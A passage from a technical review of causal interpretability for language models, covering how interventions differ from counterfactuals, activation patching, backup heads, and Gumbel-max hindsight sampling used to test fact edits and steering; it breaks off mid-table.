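The accuracy figures may also be too high. The training set appears to be the 14,560 short biographies used for the word counts, which come from the 39,369 used to test the classifiers. If so, more than a third of the test biographies were also in the training data. This would favour the classifiers trained on the original texts over those trained only on edited or decoded ones.

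The experiment also lacks a useful control. Adding flipped texts doubles the training set and gives the classifier a loose paraphrase of each biography, which might raise F1 even if the gender weren't changed. Training on the originals and texts decoded from unaltered vectors would show how much of the improvement comes from the paraphrases. Comparing the flipped texts with copies that only swap the pronouns would show whether the flip is worth the extra work.

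### Training on flipped vectors

A classifier that takes vectors as input can train on the flipped vectors without an inverter. Lemberger and Saillenfest added one flipped vector for each biography in the training set. The average gap, weighted by the size of each profession, fell from 0.070 to 0.060, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 79.1%. Training instead on vectors with gender erased gave practically the same result, with a gap of 0.059 and an accuracy of 79.1%.

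Flipping gender also changed the new classifier's predictions by 0.003 on average, down from 0.088. The test used the same kind of flip as the training data, so this shows only that the classifier had learned to ignore that particular change to the vector.

Saillenfest also measured demographic disparity when he compared MUtE with the mean shift and MiMiC's affine map as sources of training data. Disparity is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive each prediction, summed over all predictions. For biographies, even a perfect classifier would have some disparity because men and women in the data have different professions. Each entry gives accuracy, gap and disparity.

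| Training data | Biographies, gender | Tweets, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 78.3% / 0.171 / 0.568 | 75.8% / 0.155 / 0.268 |
| With mean shift | 73.9% / 0.136 / 0.534 | 75.5% / 0.154 / 0.265 |
| With MiMiC's affine map | 73.3% / 0.099 / 0.449 | 75.5% / 0.144 / 0.243 |
| With MUtE, true classes | 75.6% / 0.099 / 0.464 | 75.3% / 0.114 / 0.168 |
| With MUtE, predicted classes | 76.1% / 0.105 / 0.470 | 75.6% / 0.109 / 0.154 |

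Disparity follows the same pattern as the gap. MUtE did about as well as MiMiC's map for biographies and clearly better for tweets.

In the last row, one set of texts had gender or dialect labels and another had profession or sentiment labels. MUtE therefore had to predict the class of each vector before flipping it. A wrong prediction moves the vector in the wrong direction, but the results were about as good as with the true classes, so some incorrect flips evidently do little harm to fairness.

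### Why a fairer classifier doesn't prove the counterfactuals correct

Lemberger and Saillenfest's fairness results give little reason for confidence in the quality of their flips, although they say the results indirectly inspire it. Erasure worked equally well, and it isn't meant to produce counterfactuals. The LEACE texts also reduced the gap in Avitan and colleagues' experiment. Repeating the biographies of real female surgeons until there are as many as for male surgeons would also stop gender from predicting who is a surgeon, without using counterfactuals.

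A wrong counterfactual might even help. If the Arkansas practitioner's label is "physician", the flipped text keeps that label although it now describes a registered nurse, so the classifier learns that "RN" doesn't rule out a physician. That may reduce the classifier's reliance on a credential more common among women, but it also teaches the classifier something false about physicians. MiMiC+, which Avitan and colleagues criticize for overusing stereotypes, had the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy of their three interventions.

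Training also doesn't depend on which original each flipped vector came from. If someone shuffled the flipped vectors among the male surgeons, so that almost every man had another man's counterpart, the training set would still contain the same vectors with the same labels, and the same procedure would produce the same classifier. The classifier's fairness therefore can't show whether any surgeon was matched with the right counterpart.

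## Why an intervention on a language model is not yet a counterfactual

A classifier can become fairer even if every flipped biography in its training data is the wrong counterpart. Similarly, experiments that alter a language model and run it again show what the altered model tends to write, but not what it would have written in place of a particular text. To find that out, a researcher also has to know something about the random draws that produced that text.

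### Two queries that differ only in the noise

Let X be whatever the researcher changes, Y the output, and u one complete setting of the noise terms. Fixing X and u fixes the output, so Yₓ(u) can stand for the output that u gives when someone sets X to x. The two queries are then:

intervention: P(Yₓ = y) = the total of P(u) over all u for which Yₓ(u) = y

counterfactual: P(Yₓ = y | x′, y′) = the total of P(u | x′, y′) over the same values of u

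The values x′ and y′ are the ones actually observed. Both queries concern the same altered model and differ only in the weight on each noise value u. An intervention draws the noise afresh, so every u keeps its ordinary probability, while a counterfactual uses only noise that could have produced the observed outcome. Ravfogel and colleagues define the two this way for language models, and point out that an intervention alone yields new samples unrelated to the original text.

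Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual query has three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. In the example of Joe's salary, u was 6,000.
2. Make the change. Joe now has four years of college.
3. Predict the outcome from the changed model with the inferred noise. For Joe, this gave 56,000.

Joe's case was unusually simple because only one value of u fitted the facts. Often many values fit, so the answer is a probability.

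### Same frequencies, opposite answers

The salary equation was given in advance, but researchers who have only the results of interventions may be unable to tell which equation is right.

Suppose a model has an internal switch, and that its next word is always "he" or "she". A fair coin, hidden from the researcher, decides between them. Two versions of the model, Follow and Reverse, treat the coin differently when the switch is on:

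| Coin | Switch off, both models | Switch on, Follow | Switch on, Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | he | he | she |
| Tails | she | she | he |

Each run uses a new toss. In both models, "he" and "she" each come up half the time, whether the switch is off or on, so even a million runs at each setting would not distinguish Follow from Reverse.

Suppose the switch was off and the word was "he". What would the word have been with the switch on? In both models, the coin must have shown heads. Turning the switch on and keeping heads gives "he" in Follow and "she" in Reverse, with certainty. A third model that tossed separate coins for "off" and "on" would have the same frequencies, but its counterfactual probability of "she" would be 50%. Mixtures of these mechanisms can give any counterfactual probability of "she" from 0% to 100%.

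This is why Ravfogel and colleagues say that knowing the probabilities is enough for an intervention, but a counterfactual requires a description of how the program samples a word.

The example also shows how a null result can mislead. A researcher who turned the switch on and compared frequencies would find no effect in either Follow or Reverse. That conclusion is correct for Follow, where the switch changes no text, but wrong for Reverse, where it changes every word.

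Rerunning the system with the same toss would distinguish Follow from Reverse. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on this kind of rerun. It starts with a set of candidate causal models, chooses an intervention on which they disagree, and applies it to the real system in the same context that produced the observed outcome. It then discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result, and repeats these steps until no permitted intervention separates the rest. In an experiment on classifiers of coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. One intervention would be enough to separate Follow from Reverse. The method's guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates.

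### Where chance enters a language model

A given prompt always leads to the same next-word probabilities, so a researcher who changes a hidden state and runs the remaining layers gets exactly the probabilities the model would have had with that change. In the earlier example, where a change swapped the logits of "He" and "She", the probability of "She" would have been 0.67 instead of 0.24. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but computing it takes only one rerun because there is no noise to infer.

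Such a rerun can also show effects on individual prompts that cancel out in an average. For example, if a flip raises the probability of "she" by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect is zero.

A language model draws each word at random. Suppose it drew "He" before the change. A fresh run of the altered model gives "She" 67% of the time, but the counterfactual is the word the altered model would have drawn with the same random noise. Suppose there are 100 equally likely settings of the noise. The original model draws "He" in 67 of them, and the altered model draws "She" in 67. These two groups share at least 34 settings and could be identical. Given that the original word was "He", the probability that it would have been "She" is therefore anywhere from about one half to 1. The next-word probabilities can't narrow this range.

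Sometimes the range is too narrow to matter much. Suppose a flip raises the chance that a model refuses a harmful request from 10% to 60%, and that the original reply complied. Out of 100 equally likely noise settings, the model complies in 90 before the flip and refuses in 60 after it. At least 50 of those 60 must be among the 90, because only 10 settings lie outside the 90. The probability that the altered model would have refused is therefore between 50/90 and 60/90, or 56% and 67%, however the program samples.

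The range disappears if the program always picks the most probable word, since no noise is left. If the program draws words at random but records its random numbers, a researcher can reuse them in the altered model. Otherwise the researcher has to infer the noise from the text. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with a Gumbel noise model, a choice other researchers dispute.

### Changing a vector and changing a concept

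Even when the noise is known, the answer applies only to the change the researcher made, such as altering a vector. Readers usually have a different question, such as what the model would have done if the text had been about a woman.

A researcher could change the gender in "He is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida", a sentence from Barry Wax's biography, in two ways. One is to flip the gender direction in the hidden state of one word, which changes that state according to the researcher's formula. The other is to replace "He" with "She" in the prompt, so that the model computes new hidden states for "She" and every word after it. If the two methods give different next-word probabilities, neither result is wrong, because they measure the effects of different changes. Neither shows what the biography would have said if Wax had been a woman, which depends on how gender affects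 careers and on how people write about them.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar objection to claims about steering. Adding a vector may reliably make a model more polite or more likely to refuse, but this shows only that the vector can control the behaviour. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work just as well. In their example, researchers label a feature "honesty" because it matches the honest texts in their data. If those texts are also more formal, the label "formality" fits equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which label is right.

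Texts in which one concept changes without the other would help separate the two. Joshi and colleagues point to sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the individual concepts, but not their order or scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them.

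### Are counterfactual claims unverifiable?

The objection to steering belongs to a wider argument. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions could reveal it, and which rival explanations their evidence leaves open. They use refusal to illustrate Pearl's levels:

- **Association:** Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
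- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
- **Counterfactual:** On a particular prompt where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse?

They conclude that claims of the last kind are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

To show what a counterfactual claim requires, Joshi and colleagues describe a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had taken the values it has for "The Colosseum is in". Researchers often investigate this by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching makes the change but doesn't supply the causal model needed to infer the hidden factors behind the original run and hold them fixed.

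For an open model, an intervention does give a counterfactual about the model's output. The network's own equations are the causal model, and the prompt and weights determine every activation, so no hidden factor is left to infer. If someone copies the Colosseum activations into layer 5 and "Rome" becomes the most probable word, then "Rome" would have been the most probable word in the original run had layer 5 held those activations.

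Mueller, who co-wrote the paper, was more optimistic in the earlier *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), writing that counterfactuals are "easy to obtain" in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation. He used "counterfactual" to mean any activation that a component would not naturally have on the given input. Such activations are easy to set, but setting one doesn't show which text the program would have drawn or which concept has changed.

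The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds for sampled text whose noise is unknown, for claims about concepts, and for closed models that outsiders can't alter, but not for the next-word probabilities of an open model. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual. For those probabilities it does, provided that the later layers are free to respond to the change. Joshi and colleagues also ask whether someone could construct tasks on which interventions and counterfactuals provably give different answers, and Follow and Reverse are a simple case.

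The paper includes a pilot survey of how often researchers claim more than their methods can show. For 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, it compared the level of the method with the level the wording suggested. The wording suggested a higher level in 53.5% of cases, or 47.0% after leaving out those that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

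These percentages depend heavily on the coding rules. Language models did most of the annotation, and their labels agreed only moderately on the level of the wording. The rules count "encodes", "represents" and "computes" as counterfactual language, but "BERT encodes grammatical number" is a general statement about a mechanism, whereas Pearl's third level concerns what would have happened in a particular case. The survey is fair evidence that authors often use stronger words than their methods support, but weaker evidence that they make counterfactual claims.

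### When removing a cause changes nothing

Even a correct counterfactual can be misread. Mueller takes an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. If either of them had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the rocks didn't break it.

A network can behave in the same way. Suppose two components have activations A₁ and A₂, and a later component computes

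B = the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 1, setting only one of them to 0 leaves B at 1. A researcher who disables one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. But on an input where both are 0, setting A₁ to 1 raises B from 0 to 1. Mueller therefore recommends activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones.

Flipping a concept in both directions can also help, because a flip that works in only one direction may be a sign that the model has a second copy of the information. If either A₁ or A₂ is enough to signal a plural subject, changing one of them turns singular into plural but not plural into singular, because the other still signals a plural.

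Mueller acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated such complete redundancy in large language models. Tucker and colleagues found repeated information in BERT, but when several causes produce the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect.

Backups are better documented. In another version of the story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. If she hadn't thrown, his rock would have broken it. In language models, some attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, become active only when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job.

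Mueller's claim that disabling single components would reveal the main head but not its backup is true only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup compensates completely, the output stays the same and the test reveals neither head. A researcher can see what the main head contributes by disabling it while keeping the backup at its original activation.

The question "Would the output have been different without this head?" therefore has two correct answers. The answer is no if the rest of the network may respond, and yes if the backup has to stay as it was. This ambiguity doesn't come from sampling noise, and it supports Joshi and colleagues' request that researchers specify what they hold fixed.

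### Effects that don't carry through

The effects of two interventions also don't necessarily chain. If a flip at layer 5 changes the state at layer 8, and a flip at layer 8 changes the verb, the flip at layer 5 may still leave the verb unchanged.

Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He ducked because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked. But the boulder didn't cause his survival, since he would also have survived if it had never moved.

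Suppose the relevant number at layer 8 of the language model is 1, and the verb changes only if this number falls below 0. The flip at layer 5 lowers the number to 0.5, and the flip at layer 8 sets it to −1. So the flip at layer 5 changes the number at layer 8, and the flip at layer 8 changes the verb, but the flip at layer 5 does not change the verb.

Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern (2016) that together are enough for such a chain to hold. First, some value of the starting variable must be able to produce each value of the middle variable. Second, every causal path from the starting variable to the outcome must run through the middle variable. The layer example fails the first condition because the flip at layer 5 can't bring the number below 0. The boulder example fails the second because the boulder can also kill the hiker directly. Even when both conditions hold, they guarantee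 only that some change to the starting variable would alter the outcome, not necessarily the change the researcher made.

Single neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many others act alongside them. Mueller suggests that the entire residual vector, the running state that each layer reads and updates, could serve as a bottleneck. If a model processes several words, the bottleneck would have to include all their states, since later layers can also draw on the unaltered words. AlterRep changed the state of only one word. A bottleneck also only ensures that every path to the output passes through it, but an altered state at layer 8 may still be one that no change at layer 5 could produce.

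Measuring only the final output can hide part of a mechanism. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature in layer 3 that helps the model continue numbered lists. It found nothing earlier in the model that led to this feature, because it measured effects only on the next word. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the feature's activation instead. He found that features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next layer detect sequences of numbers, and features in the layer after that detect increasing sequences.

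A flip that leaves the next word unchanged may still affect an intermediate step. Mueller leaves open how far his warnings apply to methods that alter a concept's direction. He notes that a change to a single layer could miss both earlier information and backups.

### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists common claims and the level of Pearl's hierarchy each belongs to. Two of the claims also depend on whether other explanations fit the same evidence, which the hierarchy doesn't cover.

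| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Gender is readable from this layer." | Association | A probe that succeeds on new texts, compared with one trained on random labels |
| "The model uses grammatical number to choose the verb." | Intervention | Flips in both directions with the predicted effects, and controls for damage and correlated properties |
| "This change makes toxic text less frequent." | Intervention | Many fresh runs with and without the change |
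| "On this prompt, the flip would have made 'She' more probable." | Counterfactual without noise | One rerun of an open model on the same prompt |
| "The altered model would have written this text instead." | Counterfactual with noise | The original random numbers, or noise inferred from the text under a stated model of sampling |
| "Without this component, the model would have answered differently." | Counterfactual about one prompt | A rerun without the component, and a statement of whether other components may respond |
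| "This is the circuit responsible for the behaviour." | Intervention, plus uniqueness | Tests that disable and activate components, alone and in combination, to find redundant causes and backups |
| "This vector is the model's concept of honesty." | Intervention, plus identification of the concept | Texts in which honesty varies independently of other properties, and interventions that have the same effect on new kinds of text |
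| "If the lawyer had been a woman, her biography would have said this." | Counterfactual about the world | A causal model of how gender affects careers and the writing of biographies |

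## Gumbel noise: reconstructing the random choices behind a generated text

Reusing the random numbers behind a text, or inferring them from the text, requires an exact description of how the model randomly picks each word. Ravfogel and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to provide this description.

### Adding noise and taking the largest score

Let ℓ(w) be the logit of word w. The program draws an independent noise value u(w) for every word, adds it to the logit, and picks the word with the largest sum:

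next word = the w with the largest ℓ(w) + u(w)

Each word's score is the sum of its logit and a noise value u. The noise follows the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(u ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Its values average about 0.58, and more than 90% lie between −1 and 4. For example, if "He", "She" and "They" have logits 2, 1 and 0 and noise values 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4, their scores are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.4. The next word is "She" because it has the highest score.

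This procedure picks each word with exactly its softmax probability. To prove it, imagine that each word has an alarm clock that rings at time

T(w) = exp(−(ℓ(w) + u(w))) = exp(−u(w)) / exp(ℓ(w))

A larger score means an earlier time, so the clock of the word with the largest score rings first. If u is a Gumbel value, exp(−u) is larger than t with probability exp(−t), which means that exp(−u) follows an exponential distribution. Dividing exp(−u) by exp(ℓ(w)) makes the clock ring at the rate r(w) = exp(ℓ(w)), so the probability that it has not rung by time t is exp(−r(w)t).

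Let R be the sum of all the rates. The density for clock w to ring at time t is r(w)exp(−r(w)t), and the probability that all the others are still silent is exp(−(R − r(w))t). Multiplying the two and integrating over t gives

P(w rings first) = ∫ r(w) exp(−Rt) dt = r(w)/R

which is the softmax formula. Ravfogel and colleagues start from the density of the Gumbel distribution and reach the same integral by a change of variable.

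### A language model as a structural causal model

With this trick, two equations per position describe how a model generates text:

Hₜ ← the logits the model computes from the prompt and the words W₁ to Wₜ₋₁

Wₜ ← the word w with the largest Hₜ(w) + Uₜ(w)

All the randomness is in the noise U. Altering a hidden state or a parameter replaces the first equation, and forcing a particular word into the text replaces the second equation at that position. Running the changed equations with the original values of U produces the counterfactual text. Each word's logits depend on the earlier words in the new text, so one changed word can affect everything after it.

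A text has no maximum length, so this model has infinitely many variables, but the usual definition of a structural causal model allows only finitely many. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the definition to infinite models in which no chain of causes goes back forever. Here every chain goes back to the first word and stops there, so the variables can take their values one after another, and each setting of the noise gives exactly one text. Once the end-of-text marker appears, the equations set its logit to infinity and all others to minus infinity, so every later position also holds the marker.

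Economists had long used Gumbel noise to model consumer choices, but its use for counterfactuals comes from research on medical decisions. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, applied it to processes in which a doctor chooses a treatment and chance determines the patient's next state. To estimate how a particular patient would have fared if a computer had chosen the treatments, they inferred the noise from the patient's record and replayed it with the computer's treatments.

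They tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died, but according to the counterfactuals would most likely have lived under the computer's policy. Examining one such record showed why the prediction was wrong. The policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model behind it had no data on glucose.

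### Saving the noise while generating

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) independently built the same kind of causal model as Ravfogel and colleagues, but set a maximum length, so they needed only finitely many variables. They change words in the prompt or in the model's answer, rather than the model itself. For example, if a model says that its favorite color is blue and adds that it is the color of the sea, they can ask how the answer would have continued if the color had been purple.

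Chatzi and colleagues answer such questions by reusing the noise from generation. They save the state of the random number generator at each position, which is 16 integers in the PyTorch software library, and regenerate the noise from it. This takes much less space than saving every noise value, since a 500-word text has 50 million of them with a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

Restarting the random number generator from the same seed would not be enough, because it would match the noise to the wrong words. Suppose the researcher changes the fifth word of an answer and has the model continue from the prompt and the first five words. The restarted generator would give the sixth word the noise originally used for the first.

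Reusing the saved noise produces a single counterfactual text, but this works only if the original text was generated with this sampler and the random number generator states were kept.

### Hindsight sampling

For any other text, the noise has to come from the text itself. Many settings of the noise would have produced the same words, and hindsight sampling draws one of them at random. The algorithm that Ravfogel and colleagues give takes an observed text, the original model and the changed model:

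1. Run the original model on the words before a position to get the logits ℓ.
2. Draw the winning score, which belongs to the word that appears in the text, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log R, where R is again the sum of exp(ℓ) over the vocabulary.
3. Draw a score for every other word w from a Gumbel distribution shifted by ℓ(w) and cut off at the winning score.
4. Subtract each word's logit from its score. What remains is its noise.
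5. Do the same at every other position of the text.
6. Generate a new text with the changed model. At each position, add the recovered noise to the new logits and pick the word with the largest sum.

The alarm clocks explain steps 2 and 3. The time of the first ring is exponential with the total rate R whichever clock rings, so the distribution of the winning score doesn't depend on which word won. Exponential waits are also memoryless, so if clock w hasn't rung when the first one does, its remaining wait has the same distribution as if it had just started. The time for w is therefore the time of the first ring plus a new exponential wait with rate exp(ℓ(w)). Minus the logarithm of that time is the score in step 3.

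Step 4 gives improbable words high noise values on average. Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, so we can set each word's logit to log p, where p is the word's probability. The winning score then averages 0.58. Subtracting log p gives the noise for the word in the text, which averages 0.58 + log(1/p), or 1.27 for a word with a probability of 0.5 and 5.18 for one with a probability of 0.01.

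The observed text determines the logits at all its positions, so the algorithm can treat each position separately. It doesn't sample noise for the prompt's words because the model didn't draw them. Each run of the algorithm gives one possible counterfactual text, and many runs show how probable different texts are. If the model is left unchanged, every run reproduces the observed words.

Oberst and Sontag mention a simpler method, which redraws the noise until it produces the observed outcome. For a word with probability p, this takes 1/p attempts on average, so a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes an average of 10,000 attempts, while hindsight sampling needs only one.

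*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) adapts hindsight sampling to give students feedback. The method infers the noise with which a language model would have written a student's text, then replays this noise with a prompt that asks for a better score on some criterion. Its shortcut for step 2 avoids computing R by drawing the observed word's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution, restricted to values that lift the word's score above the largest logit.

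The shortcut ensures that the observed word has the highest score, but it doesn't draw the noise with the right probabilities. Suppose 100 words are equally likely and a change to the model halves the weight of the observed word relative to the others. The word stays the same about 50% of the time with exact hindsight sampling, but only about 2% of the time with the shortcut. McNichols and colleagues also multiply the recovered noise by an adjustable number β, and larger values keep the new text closer to the student's. Picking the largest ℓ + βu is the same as picking the largest ℓ/β + u, so β also changes the model's word probabilities. Adjusting the similarity is useful for feedback, but the resulting texts are not samples from the counterfactual distribution that Ravfogel and colleagues define.

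### One word worked through

Suppose the vocabulary contains only A, B and C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and flipping a concept changes these to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The original model wrote A. What would the altered model have written with the same noise?

The table shows two possible results of hindsight sampling, using log p as the logits.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
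| First draw: original scores | 0.50 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Noise | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Scores in the altered model | −0.42 | 0.29 | −1.00 |
| Second draw: original scores | 2.00 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Noise | 2.69 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Scores in the altered model | 1.08 | 0.79 | −0.60 |

A necessarily has the highest original score in both draws. Its lead is small in the first draw, and B overtakes it. A keeps a narrow lead in the second draw.

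The clocks give the exact probabilities over all such draws. They run at rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A rings first, at time m. The rates add up to 1, so m has the density exp(−m). B would have rung x later, at a rate of 0.3, and C would have rung y later, at a rate of 0.2. The flip slows A's clock from 0.5 to 0.2, which multiplies its time by 2.5. It doubles the speed of B's clock and leaves C's alone. The new times are:

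- A: 2.5m
- B: (m + x)/2
- C: m + y

A still rings first if x > 4m and y > 1.5m. For a given m, the probability of this is exp(−0.3 × 4m) × exp(−0.2 × 1.5m) = exp(−1.5m). Averaging over m gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−1.5m) exp(−m) dm = 1/2.5 = 0.40

C rings first if y < 1.5m and x > m + 2y. For a given m and y, the second condition has the probability exp(−0.3(m + 2y)). Multiplying this by the density of y, which is 0.2exp(−0.2y), and integrating y from 0 to 1.5m gives 0.25(exp(−0.3m) − exp(−1.5m)). Averaging over m again:

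P(C) = 0.25 × (1/1.3 − 1/2.5) ≈ 0.09

That leaves about 0.51 for B. The same method gives the results for texts in which the original word was B or C.

| Original word | Altered model writes A | Altered model writes B | Altered model writes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Unknown (fresh noise) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first three rows, weighted by how often the original model writes each word (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), average to the last row. Reusing the noise therefore doesn't change how often the altered model writes each word overall. It only affects which original words are paired with which new ones.

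For any number of words, the probability that word i stays the same is

P(i stays) = 1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ, p′ⱼ × pᵢ/p′ᵢ)

where p stands for the original probabilities and p′ for the new ones. For A, the three terms in the sum are 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 1/2.5 again.

In the earlier example, a flip exchanged the logits of "He" and "She". From the probabilities alone, we could tell only that an original "He" would have been "She" in at least half of cases, and possibly all. With Gumbel noise, an original "He" becomes "She" with a probability of about 0.59, stays "He" with 0.37, and becomes "They" with 0.04.

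### Counterfactual stability

Some of the zeros in the table follow from a rule that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability: an observed outcome i may switch to another outcome j only if

p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ

In words, j's probability must have risen relative to i's. In the example, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. A can therefore become B or C, C can become only B, and B can't change. A can become C even though C's probability is the same after the flip, because A's has fallen.

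Gumbel noise always obeys the rule, because the noise is the same before and after the change. If the original model wrote i, then i had the higher score:

log pᵢ + uᵢ > log pⱼ + uⱼ

If the altered model writes j, then j has the higher score:

log p′ⱼ + uⱼ > log p′ᵢ + uᵢ

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and gives log p′ⱼ − log pⱼ > log p′ᵢ − log pᵢ, which is the rule written in logarithms.

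With only two outcomes, stability determines the exact counterfactual probability. In the earlier example of a model that complied with a harmful request, the probabilities alone imply a chance between 56% and 67% that the altered model would have refused. If a single draw decides between refusing and complying, stability fixes that chance at 56%, because the alteration made refusing more probable and so no refusal can turn into compliance.

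With three or more outcomes, other mechanisms also satisfy the rule but give different probabilities, and researchers disagree about which to use.

### Sampling from a shortened list

Many programs sample from only part of the vocabulary. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the most probable words whose total probability exceeds a threshold p. Ravfogel and colleagues treat this selection as part of the model's computation by setting the logits of the excluded words to a very low number, after which the Gumbel-max trick works as before. The noise of an excluded word is unconstrained, because the word would have lost with almost any noise value. The researcher has to know which selection rule the program used. Under top-k sampling, no setting of the noise can explain a word outside the k most probable ones.

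Chatzi and colleagues point out that this kind of selection can break counterfactual stability. Suppose a model that keeps only the top two words gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and writes B. A change then makes the probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. B has become more probable and A less probable, so under stability the word should not switch from B to A. But B is no longer in the top two, so the altered model has to write A or C, and with the same noise it writes A about 31% of the time. Stability still holds for the probabilities after the selection, where B's has fallen to zero.

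### Texts of different lengths

If the altered model finishes earlier than the original, the remaining noise goes unused. If it writes a longer text, the later positions have no observed words from which to infer the noise, so Ravfogel et al. and McNichols et al. both draw fresh noise for them.

If the model ended the text itself, it chose the end-of-text marker at the position after the last word, and that choice gives information about the noise there. The algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues infers noise only for the words and samples new noise for this position. Even an unchanged model could therefore write past the original ending, although its counterfactual should be identical to the original. Treating the end marker as the last observed word would fix this. If a length limit cut the text off, there is no marker and the algorithm is correct.

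### After the texts diverge

Each noise value belongs to a vocabulary word at a numbered position, regardless of what the word means there. As long as the two texts line up word for word, the noise is likely to preserve choices that the flip didn't affect. If "He" becomes "She" in the lawyer's sentence and the other words keep their positions, the tenth word will probably still be "Florida". If "Florida" had a probability of 0.02, its recovered noise is about 3.9 higher than average, which has roughly the same effect as multiplying its weight by 50.

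Suppose the altered model begins "She is also admitted", so that every later word comes one position later. The noise that favors "Florida" now applies after "before the courts", where the next word should be "in", so even a fifty-fold advantage will rarely produce "Florida". At the next position, where the name of a state belongs, the recovered noise favors the full stop that ended the original sentence. The choice of state is therefore almost a fresh random draw, and the sentence may well end in "Texas". This is by definition the correct same-noise counterfactual, but it doesn't show that the model associates women with Texas.

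The clocks show how much of the original noise carries over. For the word that appeared in the original text, exp(−u) equals pm, its original probability multiplied by the time of the first ring. For every other word, it equals pm plus a fresh exponential value. If a word originally had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and didn't appear, pm is usually tiny, so its noise is practically new. Once the texts have diverged so far that the likely words at a position were all unlikely there in the original, the altered model samples almost as it would in a fresh run, except that it is more likely to pick the word originally in that position. Counterfactual stability still holds at each position, but it compares probabilities from two different contexts, so it doesn't guarantee that the texts stay similar.

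In one example, Chatzi and colleagues took a story about a captain named Lyra and renamed her Maeve in the first sentence. The second sentence stayed the same. The third originally included "Lyra finally spotted the island", but the new version used "she" instead of a name, and the story differed from there on. The noise at that position favored "Lyra", which no longer fitted the story, much more than "Maeve".

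The same word can also mean something different in the counterfactual. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, a model plays a game by writing the number of an option. It meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely again, so the model's choice to hide from the bear raises the chance that it faces the lion.

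The same paper argues that the noise is undefined when the new situation adds an option, and its comparison sets the missing value to zero. This problem comes from restricting the draw to the listed options. In the causal model that Ravfogel and colleagues use, every word in the vocabulary has a noise value at every position, including numbers that label options that weren't offered. Excluding an option works like top-k sampling, which leaves its noise unconstrained, so a fresh Gumbel draw would be the consistent choice. The new option then has a noise value, but the noise for "2" still favors "2", whatever option that number now labels.

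## What same-noise counterfactuals have shown about language models

Someone who edits one fact in a language model usually wants the model to write about everything else as before. Same-noise counterfactuals can test this. With the same noise, the unedited model would reproduce the original text, so any difference must come from the edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran this test on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b with five changes:

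- Two edits with MEMIT, a method by Meng and colleagues (2023) that adjusts some of a model's weights to replace a stored fact. One moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the other moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Truthfulness steering, which shifts the output of the model's attention modules in a fixed direction.
- Gender steering, which applies MiMiC's male-to-female map to the hidden states of layer 16.
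- Instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions being followed.

The prompts were the first five words of 500 random sentences from English Wikipedia. The original model continued each with up to 25 tokens. The researchers then inferred the noise by hindsight sampling and replayed it in the altered model. Few of these sentences concern the Louvre, koalas or gender, so a precise edit should leave most of them unchanged.

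In the table, "shared beginning" is the fraction of the original sentence that comes before the first difference. The last column gives the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors from the text encoder E5-base, as a measure of how similar their meanings are.

| Change | Model | Shared beginning | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
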